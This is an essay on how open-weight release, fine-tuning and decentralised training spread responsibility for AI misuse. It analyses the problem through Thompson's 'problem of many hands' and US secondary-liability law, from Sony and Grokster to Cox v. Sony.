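# Designing AI Systems to Diffuse Responsibility, and What Inducement Liability Says About It

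## How building a system can spread responsibility for its misuse

A company can build or release a technology in a way that leaves nobody clearly responsible when somebody misuses it. It can publish an AI model for anyone to copy, train the model across machines that belong to many owners, or leave the harmful last step to an outsider. Lawyers faced this problem before AI made it more acute, in disputes over file-sharing software, gun kits and cryptocurrency tools. One legal response is the doctrine of inducement, which makes a supplier liable for other people's misuse of a product if the supplier set out to promote that misuse.

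A hypothetical case shows how responsibility can spread. A developer trains an image model and publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Because the model now has "open weights", anyone can download, run and alter it. A stranger, known only by a username, fine-tunes the model by training it a little further on nude photographs until it draws naked bodies well, then posts the altered version. A small company builds a phone app on that version and charges eight dollars a month. A man subscribes, uploads a photograph of a colleague and posts the resulting fake nude online.

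The man has probably committed a crime. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026) notes that the federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. But he may be hard to find or have no money, and the colleague will want to know who else is responsible for the picture.

Each of the others has a true defence. The developer made a general-purpose model whose licence forbids this use, never saw the photograph and could not have stopped the man. The stranger earned nothing from the file and had never heard of the app, and most nude pictures are lawful. The app company trained no model, and its terms of service ban pictures of real people. Even the man can say that he has no technical skill and could not have made the picture without the other three.

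This chain is ordinary. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, divide generative AI into a supply chain of eight stages and note that whoever fine-tunes a model may not be whoever first trained it. They also describe a bare model as an inert artefact that only experts with substantial computing power can use until someone builds a service around it. In the example, then, the harm becomes easy to cause two steps away from the developer.

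### What a design can take from its maker

If the developer had instead offered a hosted model, it would have kept the model on its own servers and let people reach it through an app or a programming interface. Every request would have passed through those servers, so the developer could have rejected the man's photograph, closed his account, kept a record of his requests and changed the model the next day, and the colleague would have known whom to sue.

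A design can remove three things. The first is control, the power to stop or limit what people do with the product. The second is knowledge of who is doing what with it. The third is an identifiable person or company that a victim or prosecutor can find and bring to court.

Releasing a model's weights openly removes the developer's control over how the model is used and its knowledge of that use. The developer cannot recall copies on other people's machines, and those machines send no record back. The licence still applies after release, but somebody has to discover a breach before anyone can enforce it. The developer is usually named on the release, but releasing the weights lets it say truthfully that it did not know about the misuse and could not have intervened.

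Third-party fine-tuning takes more control away from the developer, because outsiders can change the model's behaviour itself and may remove restraints the developer trained into it. It can also make it hard to identify who made a harmful change, since that person may be known only by a username.

In decentralised training, many parties link their computers over the internet to train one model. This mainly makes it harder to identify a responsible party, because no single company made the model and so none is the obvious defendant. The participants might still hand the finished model to one firm to host, which could control its use through filters and learn of misuse through logs. If they publish the weights instead, there is no identifiable party, no control and no knowledge of misuse.

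People have ordinary reasons for each of these choices. Open weights let researchers study a model's inner workings, and let a hospital run the model on its own computers so that patients' records never leave the building. A firm that trails the market leader may win users by giving away what its rival sells. Fine-tuning saves money. Lee and colleagues write that some models take months and millions of dollars to train, while others take a weekend, and a business that needs a model for one narrow job will rarely want to pay for the first kind. Decentralised training lets people without a data centre pool their hardware instead of depending on the few companies that own one.

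Much the same was true of file sharing. In its 2005 *Grokster* decision, the U.S. Supreme Court said that networks without a central server had advantages in security, cost and efficiency, and noted that universities, government agencies and libraries used them. A design that leaves its maker unable to see or control how people use it is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of why the maker chose it.

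### The problem of many hands

This moral problem predates AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson still wanted to hold individuals responsible, and he disliked the two usual alternatives, which were to blame whoever was at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the whole body collectively.

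His test has two parts. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it, and insofar as they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains both parts in more detail. The people in the hypothetical chain will have an excuse for each part.

The developer will deny that it caused the misuse by saying that another laboratory would have published a model if it had not. Thompson replies that every laboratory could use this excuse, which would leave nobody responsible for something that somebody plainly did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, assuming no other act sufficient to produce that outcome was present. By that standard, releasing the weights is a cause of the fake nude, though not necessarily the main one.

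Everyone but the man will plead ignorance on the other part of Thompson's test. Thompson accepts that plea only if the ignorance is neither negligent nor deliberate, and he gives deniability as an example of deliberate ignorance. He rejects it even from people who didn't foresee the particular act, if they should have known that wrongs of that kind were probable. A developer of image models could hardly deny knowing that some people will use them to make fake nude images of people they know. This moral standard is much harsher on suppliers than the legal standard American courts apply.

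In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing, as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its programs while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues including Nissenbaum, retells her account of how the problem arises: no one person in a company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware. The paper argues that machine learning adds another layer, because a developer can now use a whole trained model as a component, and that model is already the work of many people. If the model's creator said too little about what it was for, some of the blame for a bad use downstream may belong to the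 creator.

Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that can be addressed. That seems right, but deciding who should pay for them may be harder. An investigator might trace the fake nude to the app, then to the altered file and the original release, in an afternoon and still not know who should pay. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host and deploy a model should share it when their choices contribute to the harm. Others would start with the app company because it took the money.

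Thompson's remedy is to shift attention from the outcome to the structure that made it likely, and to appoint overseers who must answer for that structure in future. This suits a ministry or an oil company, but the four parties in the chain belong to no common organisation, and nobody can appoint an overseer for them. Part of the idea still applies, because someone with the knowledge and power to choose the structure chose it. In the example, the developer made that choice when it decided to publish the weights instead of hosting the model.

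### The legal vocabulary

The man in the example is directly liable because he posted the picture himself. Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. American courts recognise several forms of it, whose names come largely from copyright law, although a fake nude would usually lead to claims outside copyright.

Someone is vicariously liable when they profit from another's wrong and decline to use a right to stop or limit it. CALI's *Indirect Infringement*, a chapter of a copyright textbook, gives the example of a department store owner who was liable for counterfeit goods that a concessionaire sold in the store.

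Contributory liability falls on someone who contributes to someone else's wrong. For more than fifty years, federal appeals courts in copyright cases asked whether the defendant knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. The Supreme Court now seems to have rejected that test, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026). In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al.* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways.

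One route to liability is inducement, which means supplying a product with the object of promoting its unlawful use, as shown by clear expression or other affirmative steps. In 1911, the Supreme Court held a film producer liable because it had advertised its films for a use that infringed an author's copyright. The other route is supplying a product tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use, such as a chip that only makes pirated games playable. Most AI models fall outside this second route because they are dual-use tools, with substantial lawful and unlawful uses.

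Outside copyright, the general rule is aiding and abetting, which means knowingly and culpably helping another person commit a wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) requires both an affirmative act and an intent to make the offence succeed. The Court's standard example is a mail-order pharmacy that ignored warnings from law enforcement. It used discounts and high-pressure selling to supply one small-town doctor with at least 300 times as much morphine as a typical physician ordered. An ordinary merchant does not become liable merely by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

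Designing a system to remove those three things seems to protect its maker more under some of these doctrines than under others. Vicarious liability depends on control, so a maker who has given up control has largely escaped it. Knowledge matters to aiding and abetting because, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained in her concurrence in *Cox*, the common law treats a person who is substantially certain of a result as though they had desired it. Someone who hands over a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, can be liable for aiding the shooting even if they didn't want it to happen. But the knowledge has to be specific. A developer that keeps no logs still knows that someone will misuse its model, but on Sotomayor's account that amounts to indifference, which is not enough for liability.

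Designs that spread responsibility protect suppliers least against inducement claims, because inducement depends on what the supplier intended. A maker with no control over the misuse and no specific knowledge of it can still be liable for having advertised it. An inducement claim does, however, still require a defendant who can be found.

### Avoiding liability and wanting the misuse

Suppose two companies each write a memo just before releasing the same image model. The first memo recommends publishing the weights and keeping no records, because if the company hosted the model, it would see what people do with it and take the blame. The second recommends publishing the weights and promoting the model on forums its likely users visit, because most of the demand is from people who want to make fake nude images of women they know.

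Both companies take the same step, and both expect misuse. The first chose its design to escape liability, which can be called an avoidance purpose. The second wants the misuse to happen. One way to tell them apart is to ask what each would lose if all misuse stopped. The first would lose nothing and would face less legal risk, while the second would lose its market. Inducement liability plainly applies to the second company once it acts on its memo. It is much less clear whether the first memo should count at all against the people who wrote it.

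There is a decent argument that courts should not treat avoiding liability as proof of a wish for the harm. People routinely arrange their affairs to limit their liability, as anyone who forms a limited company does, and nobody infers that the shareholders hope the company will injure someone. Treating avoidance as proof would also punish firms whose lawyers put their worries in writing and spare firms whose lawyers raised them by phone.

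Thompson's point about deniability weighs against this. The first company foresaw the misuse and then chose the arrangement that left it least able to notice or prevent it, which is worse than never having thought about misuse. Cooper and colleagues report Nissenbaum's concern that nobody would step forward to accept blame, "whether due to genuine puzzlement or intentional avoidance". Having many contributors to a large software project mostly produces puzzlement. A company that brings in extra contributors to create that puzzlement is intentionally avoiding blame, even if it regrets the harm to every victim.

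So far the U.S. Supreme Court has given this objection little weight. Mexico sued American gun makers over weapons that reached its drug cartels, alleging that they had deliberately taken a "see-no-evil, hear-no-evil, speak-no-evil approach" to distribution. The manufacturers sold to wholesalers, who sold to dealers, some of whom sold to traffickers. The Court unanimously held that the complaint plausibly alleged only indifference, not assistance, and that failing to police the dealers was passive conduct, which rarely supports liability. The ruling is a limited guide to AI because a federal statute shields gun makers from most such suits, and Mexico could proceed only by showing that they had knowingly broken the law. Still, the Court based its account of aiding and abetting on general principles, and a developer of open-weight models would certainly cite it.

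Courts seldom have either of the two memos. They are more likely to have a release without filters, an absence of logs and a few ambiguous emails. This evidence is consistent with wanting to help researchers, save money, avoid lawsuits or profit from the misuse, and one company may have wanted all four. The questions for the cases are whether a maker escapes responsibility by giving up control, knowledge or an identifiable party, and whether proof that it did so on purpose can ever restore that responsibility without further proof that it wanted the misuse.

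## File-sharing networks built without a centre: Napster to Grokster

Between 1999 and 2001, programmers redesigned music-sharing software several times, and each redesign left the company with less knowledge of what people copied and less power to stop them. These companies counted on a Supreme Court ruling about a video recorder to protect them, and it did until the Court examined their emails and advertisements.

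### The video recorder and the staple article

Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, a home video recorder that some owners used to copy the studios' programmes from television. The studios wanted damages and an injunction against selling the machines. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected their claim by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984).

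Sony had no contact with buyers after the sale and did not supply the programmes they copied. The case against it was therefore that it had sold the machine knowing, in general, that some buyers would infringe. Justice John Paul Stevens found no copyright precedent for liability on that basis, so he turned to patent law as the closest analogy.

American patent law makes a seller liable for knowingly selling a component specially made to infringe a patent. It exempts a "staple article", an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses. Without that exemption, a patent holder could block the sale of anything an infringer might find useful, including products it had not invented. Stevens thought the studios were asking for similar power over video recorders. He held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

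The Betamax passed easily. Surveys from both sides showed that most Betamax owners used it mainly for "time-shifting", recording a programme to watch once later. The Court's majority considered this fair use even without the copyright owner's permission, and many copyright owners did not object. Sports recordings made up 7.3% of all use, and the major leagues testified that home taping did not bother them. Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day, called home taping a service to families. Because time-shifting was clearly enough, Stevens never said how much lawful use counts as substantial.

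### What the index gave Napster

Napster, released in June 1999, left songs on its users' computers. When a user logged in, the software sent the names of their music files to Napster's servers, which added them to a central index. Other users could search by title or artist, and a server returned a list of matches from the index. When a user picked a song, the server supplied the internet address of the computer that held it, and the song travelled directly between the two machines.

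Record companies sued that December. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*, Judge Robert Beezer (2001) of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that they would probably win. Writing for the court, he followed *Sony* in refusing to infer that Napster knew of infringement merely because people could use the technology to infringe. He wrote that an operator with no information about specific infringing files could not be a contributory infringer just because of how its system worked. But the record companies had notified Napster of thousands of files. Napster knew that specific infringing songs were available and did not block the users who supplied them, although it could have.

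The index also exposed Napster to vicarious liability. The company had reserved the right to close any account for any reason, and its future revenue depended on attracting more users, who came for the music. But Beezer limited Napster's duty to police its system. Napster's servers read the names of files but not their contents, so its power to police was "cabined by the system's current architecture". It had to search its index as thoroughly as it could, but it did not have to find infringement that the system's design prevented it from detecting. On that reasoning, a company with no index would have almost nothing to search.

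### Taking the index away

*When Code Isn't Law* (Wu, 2003) traces how the designs changed. My.MP3, a service from the same period as Napster, stored songs on its own servers, and the courts readily held it liable. Napster left the songs on users' computers but kept a central index. Gnutella, which two programmers at an AOL subsidiary released in March 2000, had no such index. A user's computer sent its request to the computers connected to it, which passed it on to others, and any computer that had the song replied. Every computer had the same role, and no company ran any part of the search.

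Gnutella worked badly without a centre. In late July 2000, after a judge first ruled against Napster, thousands of Napster users tried to switch to Gnutella, and the network crashed. It stayed unusable for more than a month. Nobody could make people contribute, either. Researchers at Xerox found that almost 70% of Gnutella users shared no files, while 1% of the computers supplied nearly half of the responses.

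FastTrack, which Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis wrote later that year, brought the index back but put it on users' machines. The software turned computers with fast connections into "supernodes". Each supernode kept a temporary index of the files on the computers connected to it and could pass requests to other supernodes. By late 2001 FastTrack had between two and four million users online at a time.

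Grokster licensed FastTrack. StreamCast's program, Morpheus, started on FastTrack and later switched to Gnutella. Neither company ran a server through which requests or songs passed, so neither could tell who was copying what.

In 2003 a trial judge held that Grokster and StreamCast were not liable for the versions of their software they were then distributing, but did not rule on earlier versions. Judge Sidney Thomas (2004) affirmed that ruling for the Ninth Circuit in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster Ltd.* Because the software had substantial lawful uses, the court required the studios to show that the companies knew of specific infringements when they could act on that knowledge. The studios had told the companies about eight million copyrighted files, but without an index the companies could not act on the information. The vicarious liability claim failed because the companies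 could not supervise their users and had no separate duty to police them.

The design had so far worked for its makers. The European Audiovisual Observatory attributes the difference from Napster's case to the decentralised index. According to the Congressional Research Service, no court had previously accepted the *Sony* defence in a case of this kind.

### Design as avoidance

Wu, then a law professor at the University of Virginia, wrote his article when only the trial judge had ruled. He compares the programmer to a tax lawyer, who looks for gaps between a law's aims and its reach in practice, then adapts behaviour to fit them. People who dislike a law can try to change it, usually by lobbying, or avoid it by making punishment less likely. Lobbying takes organisation, because everybody benefits from a repeal whether or not they helped to pay for it. People can avoid a law without organising,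 because whoever pays for avoidance keeps the benefit.

His example is a driver who would gain $50 from speeding but faces a one-in-five chance of a $500 fine. The expected fine is $100, so the driver obeys the limit. A $40 radar detector that always works cuts the expected fine to zero, and speeding now leaves the driver $10 better off. More generally, people will pay for a means of avoidance when:

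expected benefit > remaining expected penalty + cost of the means of avoidance

File-sharing software gave music listeners a free way to avoid copyright enforcement. Wu argues that copyright was unusually easy to avoid this way because its owners had almost never sued people for copying at home, relying instead on suing gatekeepers, such as publishers and record manufacturers, who could copy on a large scale. A network without intermediaries leaves copyright owners with only individual users to pursue. Public attitudes also made copyright easier to avoid. In a 2000 survey by the Pew Internet Project, 78% of people who downloaded music did not consider it stealing.

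The best evidence for this reading is how much performance the designers gave up. A central index made searching faster and the network more stable, and Gnutella's crash showed the problems of doing without one. Wu describes a direct trade-off in which removing an intermediary leaves one fewer target for a lawsuit but creates another problem for the network. The inference is not conclusive, because a company that gives its software away also saves money by not running servers. Still, a design that reduces its maker's legal risk but makes the product worse for users is better evidence that the maker meant to avoid liability than a design that reduces the risk and improves the product.

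His account also makes it harder to separate escaping liability from wanting the misuse. In his model, the designer is an entrepreneur who helps other people avoid the law. A file-sharing company kept free music available to its users by staying out of court, and it made money from their use.

### When ignorance counts as knowledge

The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, had already ruled against a design that kept its operator ignorant. Aimster let people swap files through instant-messaging services and encrypted the transfers, so its operator could say he did not know what users were copying. In *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (2003), Judge Richard Posner wrote that wilful blindness is a form of knowledge, and that an otherwise liable company could not gain immunity by using encryption to avoid learning what it strongly suspected.

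Posner accepted that encryption has a legitimate use in protecting privacy, but other evidence showed that Aimster expected people to share copyrighted songs. Its tutorial used such songs as examples of files to share, and for a monthly fee Club Aimster made the most popular songs easier to download. Aimster also failed to show that anybody had ever used the service lawfully. Posner added that a provider facing substantial infringement should have to show that preventing it would have been disproportionately expensive. Under this test, a court considers the cost of a safer design and doesn't need proof that the provider wished to cause harm.

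In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. StreamCast's conduct came close to that description. It turned down another company's offer to help monitor infringement and blocked the internet addresses of organisations it believed were monitoring its networks. The Ninth Circuit cleared it anyway, a year after *Aimster*. Posner's reasoning in *Aimster* probably has less force in copyright cases now that *Cox v. Sony* (2026) has ruled out contributory liability based on knowledge alone.

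### Grokster in the Supreme Court

In June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Ninth Circuit. Justice David Souter wrote for the Court that *Sony* stops courts from presuming an intent to cause infringement "solely from the design or distribution" of a product with substantial lawful uses, but does not require them to ignore other evidence of that intent.

Souter took the inducement rule from patent law. A copyright owner must prove that the distributor set out to promote infringement and that users did infringe. Knowing that users infringe is not enough to make the distributor liable. Ordinary acts such as offering technical support or product updates are not enough either, according to the summary in the Supreme Court Reporter, a published edition of the Court's rulings.

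Three kinds of evidence persuaded Justice Souter. The most important was that both Grokster and StreamCast had tried to attract former Napster users. StreamCast gave away a Napster-compatible program to collect the email addresses of people it hoped to move to its own program, Morpheus. An executive wrote that if Napster closed, StreamCast would be ready "to capture the flood of their 32 million users". One draft advertisement warned that the courts might shut Napster down and asked, "What will you do to get around it?" StreamCast's chief technology officer said that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because a lawsuit would bring publicity.

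The evidence against Grokster was weaker. It had put codes in its website so that people searching for Napster would find it, and it had sent users a newsletter promoting popular copyrighted material. Nobody had established whether StreamCast ever published its draft advertisements, but Souter thought this made no difference because the drafts revealed the company's purpose.

The companies had also made no attempt to build a filter. The Ninth Circuit had considered this irrelevant because they had no duty to monitor their users, but Souter thought it reinforced the other evidence that they meant to help users infringe. The companies sold advertisements that appeared while people used the software, so their revenue grew with use, most of which was infringing.

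Of the three kinds of evidence, only the courting of Napster's users could have supported the case alone. Souter said that the advertising revenue would not by itself justify an inference of unlawful intent. In footnote 12 he added that, without other evidence of intent, a court could not hold a company liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if its product had substantial lawful uses, since *Sony* would otherwise protect very little.

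Souter did not treat the lack of a central server as evidence of bad intent. But the difficulty of suing individual users, which Wu had identified as the networks' main advantage, counted against the companies. Souter wrote that when people infringe copyright on this scale with a widely shared product, the distributor may be the only practical defendant.

The justices disagreed about how the case would have come out without the emails. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by two colleagues, thought the evidence of lawful use was too weak to clear the companies under *Sony*. Much of that evidence came from people with little direct knowledge. The film archivist Richard Prelinger had declared that he welcomed people sharing his films through programs such as Grokster, but he told lawyers under questioning that he had no understanding of Grokster. Ginsburg added that even a large number of lawful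 files might be trivial compared with the total.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Stevens and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought the software passed the *Sony* test. The studios' own expert had classed 75% of the available files as infringing and another 15% as probably infringing. That left about 10%, close to the 9% or so of recording that was authorised in *Sony*. Ginsburg objected that the expert had lacked the information to classify the remaining files. Breyer replied in effect that the test depends on what a product is capable of, and he expected lawful sharing to grow.

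Breyer also worried that under a stricter test, inventors might have to defend their business plans and forecasts in long trials and face damages of up to $30,000 for each work infringed. He thought judges were poorly equipped to settle the technical questions. Companies that sold filters had told the Court that filtering was easy, while several apparently disinterested computer scientists had said it was not.

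The other three justices took no position on this dispute, so the Court never decided whether an equally decentralised company with a clean record would have won. Such a company seems more likely to win now that *Cox* has narrowed contributory liability.

### StreamCast, LimeWire and isoHunt

Grokster settled in November 2005 for $50 million and stopped distributing its software. StreamCast kept litigating, and in 2006 Judge Stephen Wilson, who had cleared it in 2003, held it liable for inducement, citing its pursuit of Napster's users, its technical help to infringing users and its business's dependence on infringement. In 2007 he ordered it to filter, so it had to change its software despite the decentralised design.

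In *Arista Records v. Lime Group* (2010), Judge Kimba Wood held the maker of LimeWire, a popular program for the Gnutella network, liable on similar evidence. The company had built a filter but left it off by default, and Wood did not accept this as a serious effort to reduce infringement. She also held its chief executive, Mark Gorton, personally liable. She refused to dismiss the vicarious liability claim because the company could have designed limits into its software. The Ninth Circuit had been more lenient in 2004, when it considered only the powers the companies had actually kept. LimeWire settled for $105 million in 2011.

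By then many people had moved to BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001. It divides a large file into pieces, and everyone who downloads the file also sends pieces of it to others. The original software had no search function, so people had to find a "torrent", a small file that the software uses to locate and assemble the pieces. People set up websites that collected torrents.

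Gary Fung ran several of these websites, including isoHunt. The films and songs never passed through his servers, but the Ninth Circuit held him liable for inducement in *Columbia Pictures v. Fung* (2013). He had asked users to upload torrents for the films then earning the most at the box office, and he had personally helped people find and play copyrighted films. The court rejected his arguments that the inducement rule covered only products and that the studios had to connect each infringement to something he had said. If he offered a service intending people to infringe with it, he was liable for infringement through that service, whether or not a particular user had seen his messages. He later agreed to close isoHunt and accept a $110 million judgment.

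No court has held Cohen liable for what people copied with BitTorrent. The studios pursued websites such as Fung's, and in November 2005 they reached an agreement with Cohen that his company would remove links to pirated films from its search engine. He had not promoted his software as a way to get free films, and people used it for lawful purposes such as distributing free operating systems. After *Grokster*, however, journalists noticed an old page on his website that listed digital piracy among the purposes of the systems he built. Cohen said that the page was a parody and that he had written it in 1999, before he started work on BitTorrent. No judge had to decide how much it showed about why he designed the software.

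### Did having no centre help?

Removing the central index helped Grokster at first. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Grokster would probably have lost as Napster did if it had had one. Without the index, both of the claims that had succeeded against Napster failed, and the studios had to prove Grokster's purpose, which is harder to prove than a power to block accounts.

Decentralised design may also have delayed legal defeat. A judge ordered Napster to stop the infringement about 13 months after its release, whereas LimeWire stayed in business for about ten years. That comparison overstates the design's effect, because the record companies did not sue LimeWire until 2006. StreamCast was ruled liable almost five years after the first complaint.

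Once the courts examined purpose, having no centre did little to protect companies that had openly sought out infringers. It could even weaken their defence, because a company that had no filter and could not see its users' copying had little evidence that it wanted to reduce infringement. StreamCast's efforts to block outside monitors also made its ignorance look deliberate. But on Souter's reasoning, such evidence mattered because it supported messages and plans that already pointed to an intent to promote infringement.

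BitTorrent is the closest thing to a test of whether decentralisation protects a developer who does not promote infringement, but it is a weak test. No court ruled for or against Bram Cohen, its creator. He may have avoided liability as much because he was willing to cooperate with the studios and they chose other targets as because of how his software worked.

### Did the judgments reduce infringement?

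The judgments closed companies, but many users moved to other networks. Napster had 26.4 million active users in February 2001, the month of the appeal ruling, according to figures Wu cites. Its use had fallen by 65%, according to a report that July. Before the end of the year, FastTrack had become the largest network since Napster.

The clearest early decline in downloading came after September 2003, when the record industry began suing individuals who shared music. Surveys that Breyer cites in his opinion on FindLaw found that the number of people downloading files fell from about 35 million to about 23 million within a year. By March 2005 the number had risen slightly but was still well below its peak. Courts were siding with Grokster and StreamCast during most of this period, so judgments against software makers can hardly explain the fall. Some of the fall may reflect false survey answers,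 since people who had just read about the lawsuits had a reason to deny downloading.

Legal alternatives were also improving. Among people who still downloaded music, the share who had used paid services rose from 24% to 43% in a year, while the share using free ones fell from 58% to 41%.

LimeWire's closure is somewhat better evidence of a judgment's effect. The market research firm NPD Group estimated that 9% of American internet users were getting music through file-sharing networks in the last quarter of 2010, just after a court order shut LimeWire down, compared with 16% in late 2007. Some of LimeWire's users had already switched to FrostWire, a program built from LimeWire's code. Free online music and licensed downloads also spread over those three years, so NPD's figures cannot show how much of the decline came from the judgment.

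## Cox v. Sony and the first rulings on AI companies

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million American subscribers. Some of them copied music using BitTorrent and similar programs, none of which Cox made, and in 2018 Sony and other music companies sued Cox over it. In that case, the Supreme Court had to decide whether a supplier is liable for its customers' infringement if it knows about the infringement and keeps serving them.

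The music companies had hired MarkMonitor, a firm whose software detected illegal copying and traced it to an internet address. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's account. Cox said it warned a subscriber after the second notice and, after further notices, cut off access until the subscriber responded or called. After 13 notices, a subscriber could lose the service permanently. Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also pointed to statements by Cox employees who resented the notices and wanted to protect subscription revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement the notices identified.

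In 2019 a federal jury in Virginia awarded the music companies $1 billion, almost $100,000 for each of more than 10,000 works, as Stohr reports in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, threw out the vicarious half of the verdict. Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did online, so in the court's view it did not profit directly from their infringement, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). But the court upheld the contributory half, reasoning that supplying a product knowing that the recipient would infringe with it was culpable enough. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the contributory ruling.

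### Why knowledge was not enough

Justice Clarence Thomas began by noting that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. Earlier courts had created that liability, and he was "loath to expand" it beyond the Supreme Court's precedents. He read those precedents as allowing only two ways to prove the necessary intent, by showing inducement or a service tailored to infringement, and he matched each to a provision of the patent statute.

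Under the rule as he stated it, Cox had to win. The Fourth Circuit had held Cox liable only because Cox kept serving customers it knew were infringing, which fits neither route to liability. The court had not suggested that Cox encouraged anyone to infringe, and it had not denied that internet access has substantial lawful uses.

Thomas gave little reason why knowledge plus continued service should not prove intent, beyond quoting earlier cases. In the 1911 film case, the Court had said that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" about a buyer's plans was not enough. The *Sony* and *Grokster* opinions contain similar statements. But Cox, unlike the maker of the Betamax, could have closed the account behind each internet address in the notices. Napster lost in 2001 on very similar facts, and Thomas did not discuss why the ability to close accounts no longer matters.

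He did count Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations as evidence against inducement, because a company that tells its customers to stop infringing is discouraging infringement, however half-heartedly. But the holding does not require a provider to take such measures to escape liability. A court could hold a provider that sent no warnings liable for inducement only if it had encouraged infringement. This matters for developers of open-weight models, who cannot suspend a user and can usually point only to a licence that forbids the misuse, much like the clause against infringement in Cox's contracts.

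### Justice Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the majority's rule. She accepted both routes to liability but denied that they were the only ones. In *Grokster* the Court had said that its Betamax ruling did not displace other theories of secondary liability, and that courts could still draw on fault-based rules from the common law. Sotomayor objected that the majority had ruled out one such rule, aiding and abetting, "without any meaningful explanation". She argued that Congress's silence could not justify this, because the Court had held more than forty years earlier that the Copyright Act implies secondary liability, and Congress had since passed laws on that understanding.

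She was referring to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which gives internet providers a "safe harbour" defence against secondary liability if they adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances. Cox could not use the defence because a court had already found its policy inadequate. Sony argued that the defence would be pointless if providers faced no liability for serving known infringers. Thomas answered that the statute creates defences and does not itself make anyone liable.

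That is correct as a reading of the statute, but it does not answer Sotomayor's point about incentives. The risk of liability gave providers a reason to police repeat infringers, and the new rule removes almost all of that risk. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would no longer have any effect. Sotomayor described a customer who walks into a provider's shop and says he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous provider cut him off after years of piracy. The new provider can sell him one without fear of liability. It can also knowingly connect a company whose website hosts only pirated material.

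Sotomayor seems to have the better argument on precedent, since the passages she quotes from *Grokster* plainly leave room for other theories of liability. Whether providers will now stop policing their networks is a factual question. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could watch whether they do and, if it dislikes the result, write a standard for contributory liability into the Copyright Act.

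Sotomayor would have decided the case by asking whether Cox aided and abetted its customers. In her view, that claim failed because Cox's knowledge was not specific enough to show that it intended to help them infringe, and Cox was at most indifferent. Cox could learn from a notice which connection had been used, but not whether the infringer was someone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet companies with thousands of customers of their own, and Sotomayor compared them to the wholesalers between the gun makers and the rogue dealers in Mexico's lawsuit.

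Under the majority's approach, a supplier's ignorance makes no difference, because even full knowledge would not create liability. Sotomayor considered the gap in Cox's information "fatal" to the music companies' case, so her approach could protect a company whose design keeps it ignorant. But Cox had not engineered its ignorance, which resulted from the ordinary sharing of internet connections. Sotomayor did not say how she would treat a company that deliberately designed its service to keep itself ignorant.

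### What happens to ignored notices

The ruling soon affected other litigation. On 6 April the Supreme Court vacated a $46.7 million verdict against a Texas-based company, according to Mondaq's *ISPs Off the Hook*. But some courts have left room for claims that closely resemble the one Cox defeated.

Less than a week after the decision, a federal court in Los Angeles refused to dismiss a photographer's suit against Twitter, now called X. The plaintiff in *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter* alleged that it had sent more than 100 takedown notices about images on the site and that Twitter had done nothing. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) notes that the court distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, while Twitter had allegedly ignored notices about specific works. The firm reads this to mean that *Cox* does not protect wilful blindness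 to specific infringement.

That is hard to reconcile with what Thomas wrote. He said that contributory liability cannot rest only on knowledge and insufficient action, and doing nothing is the clearest case of insufficient action. The footnote turns Cox's warnings from helpful evidence into nearly a requirement. The ruling also came at the pleading stage, when a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so it settles little even about Twitter.

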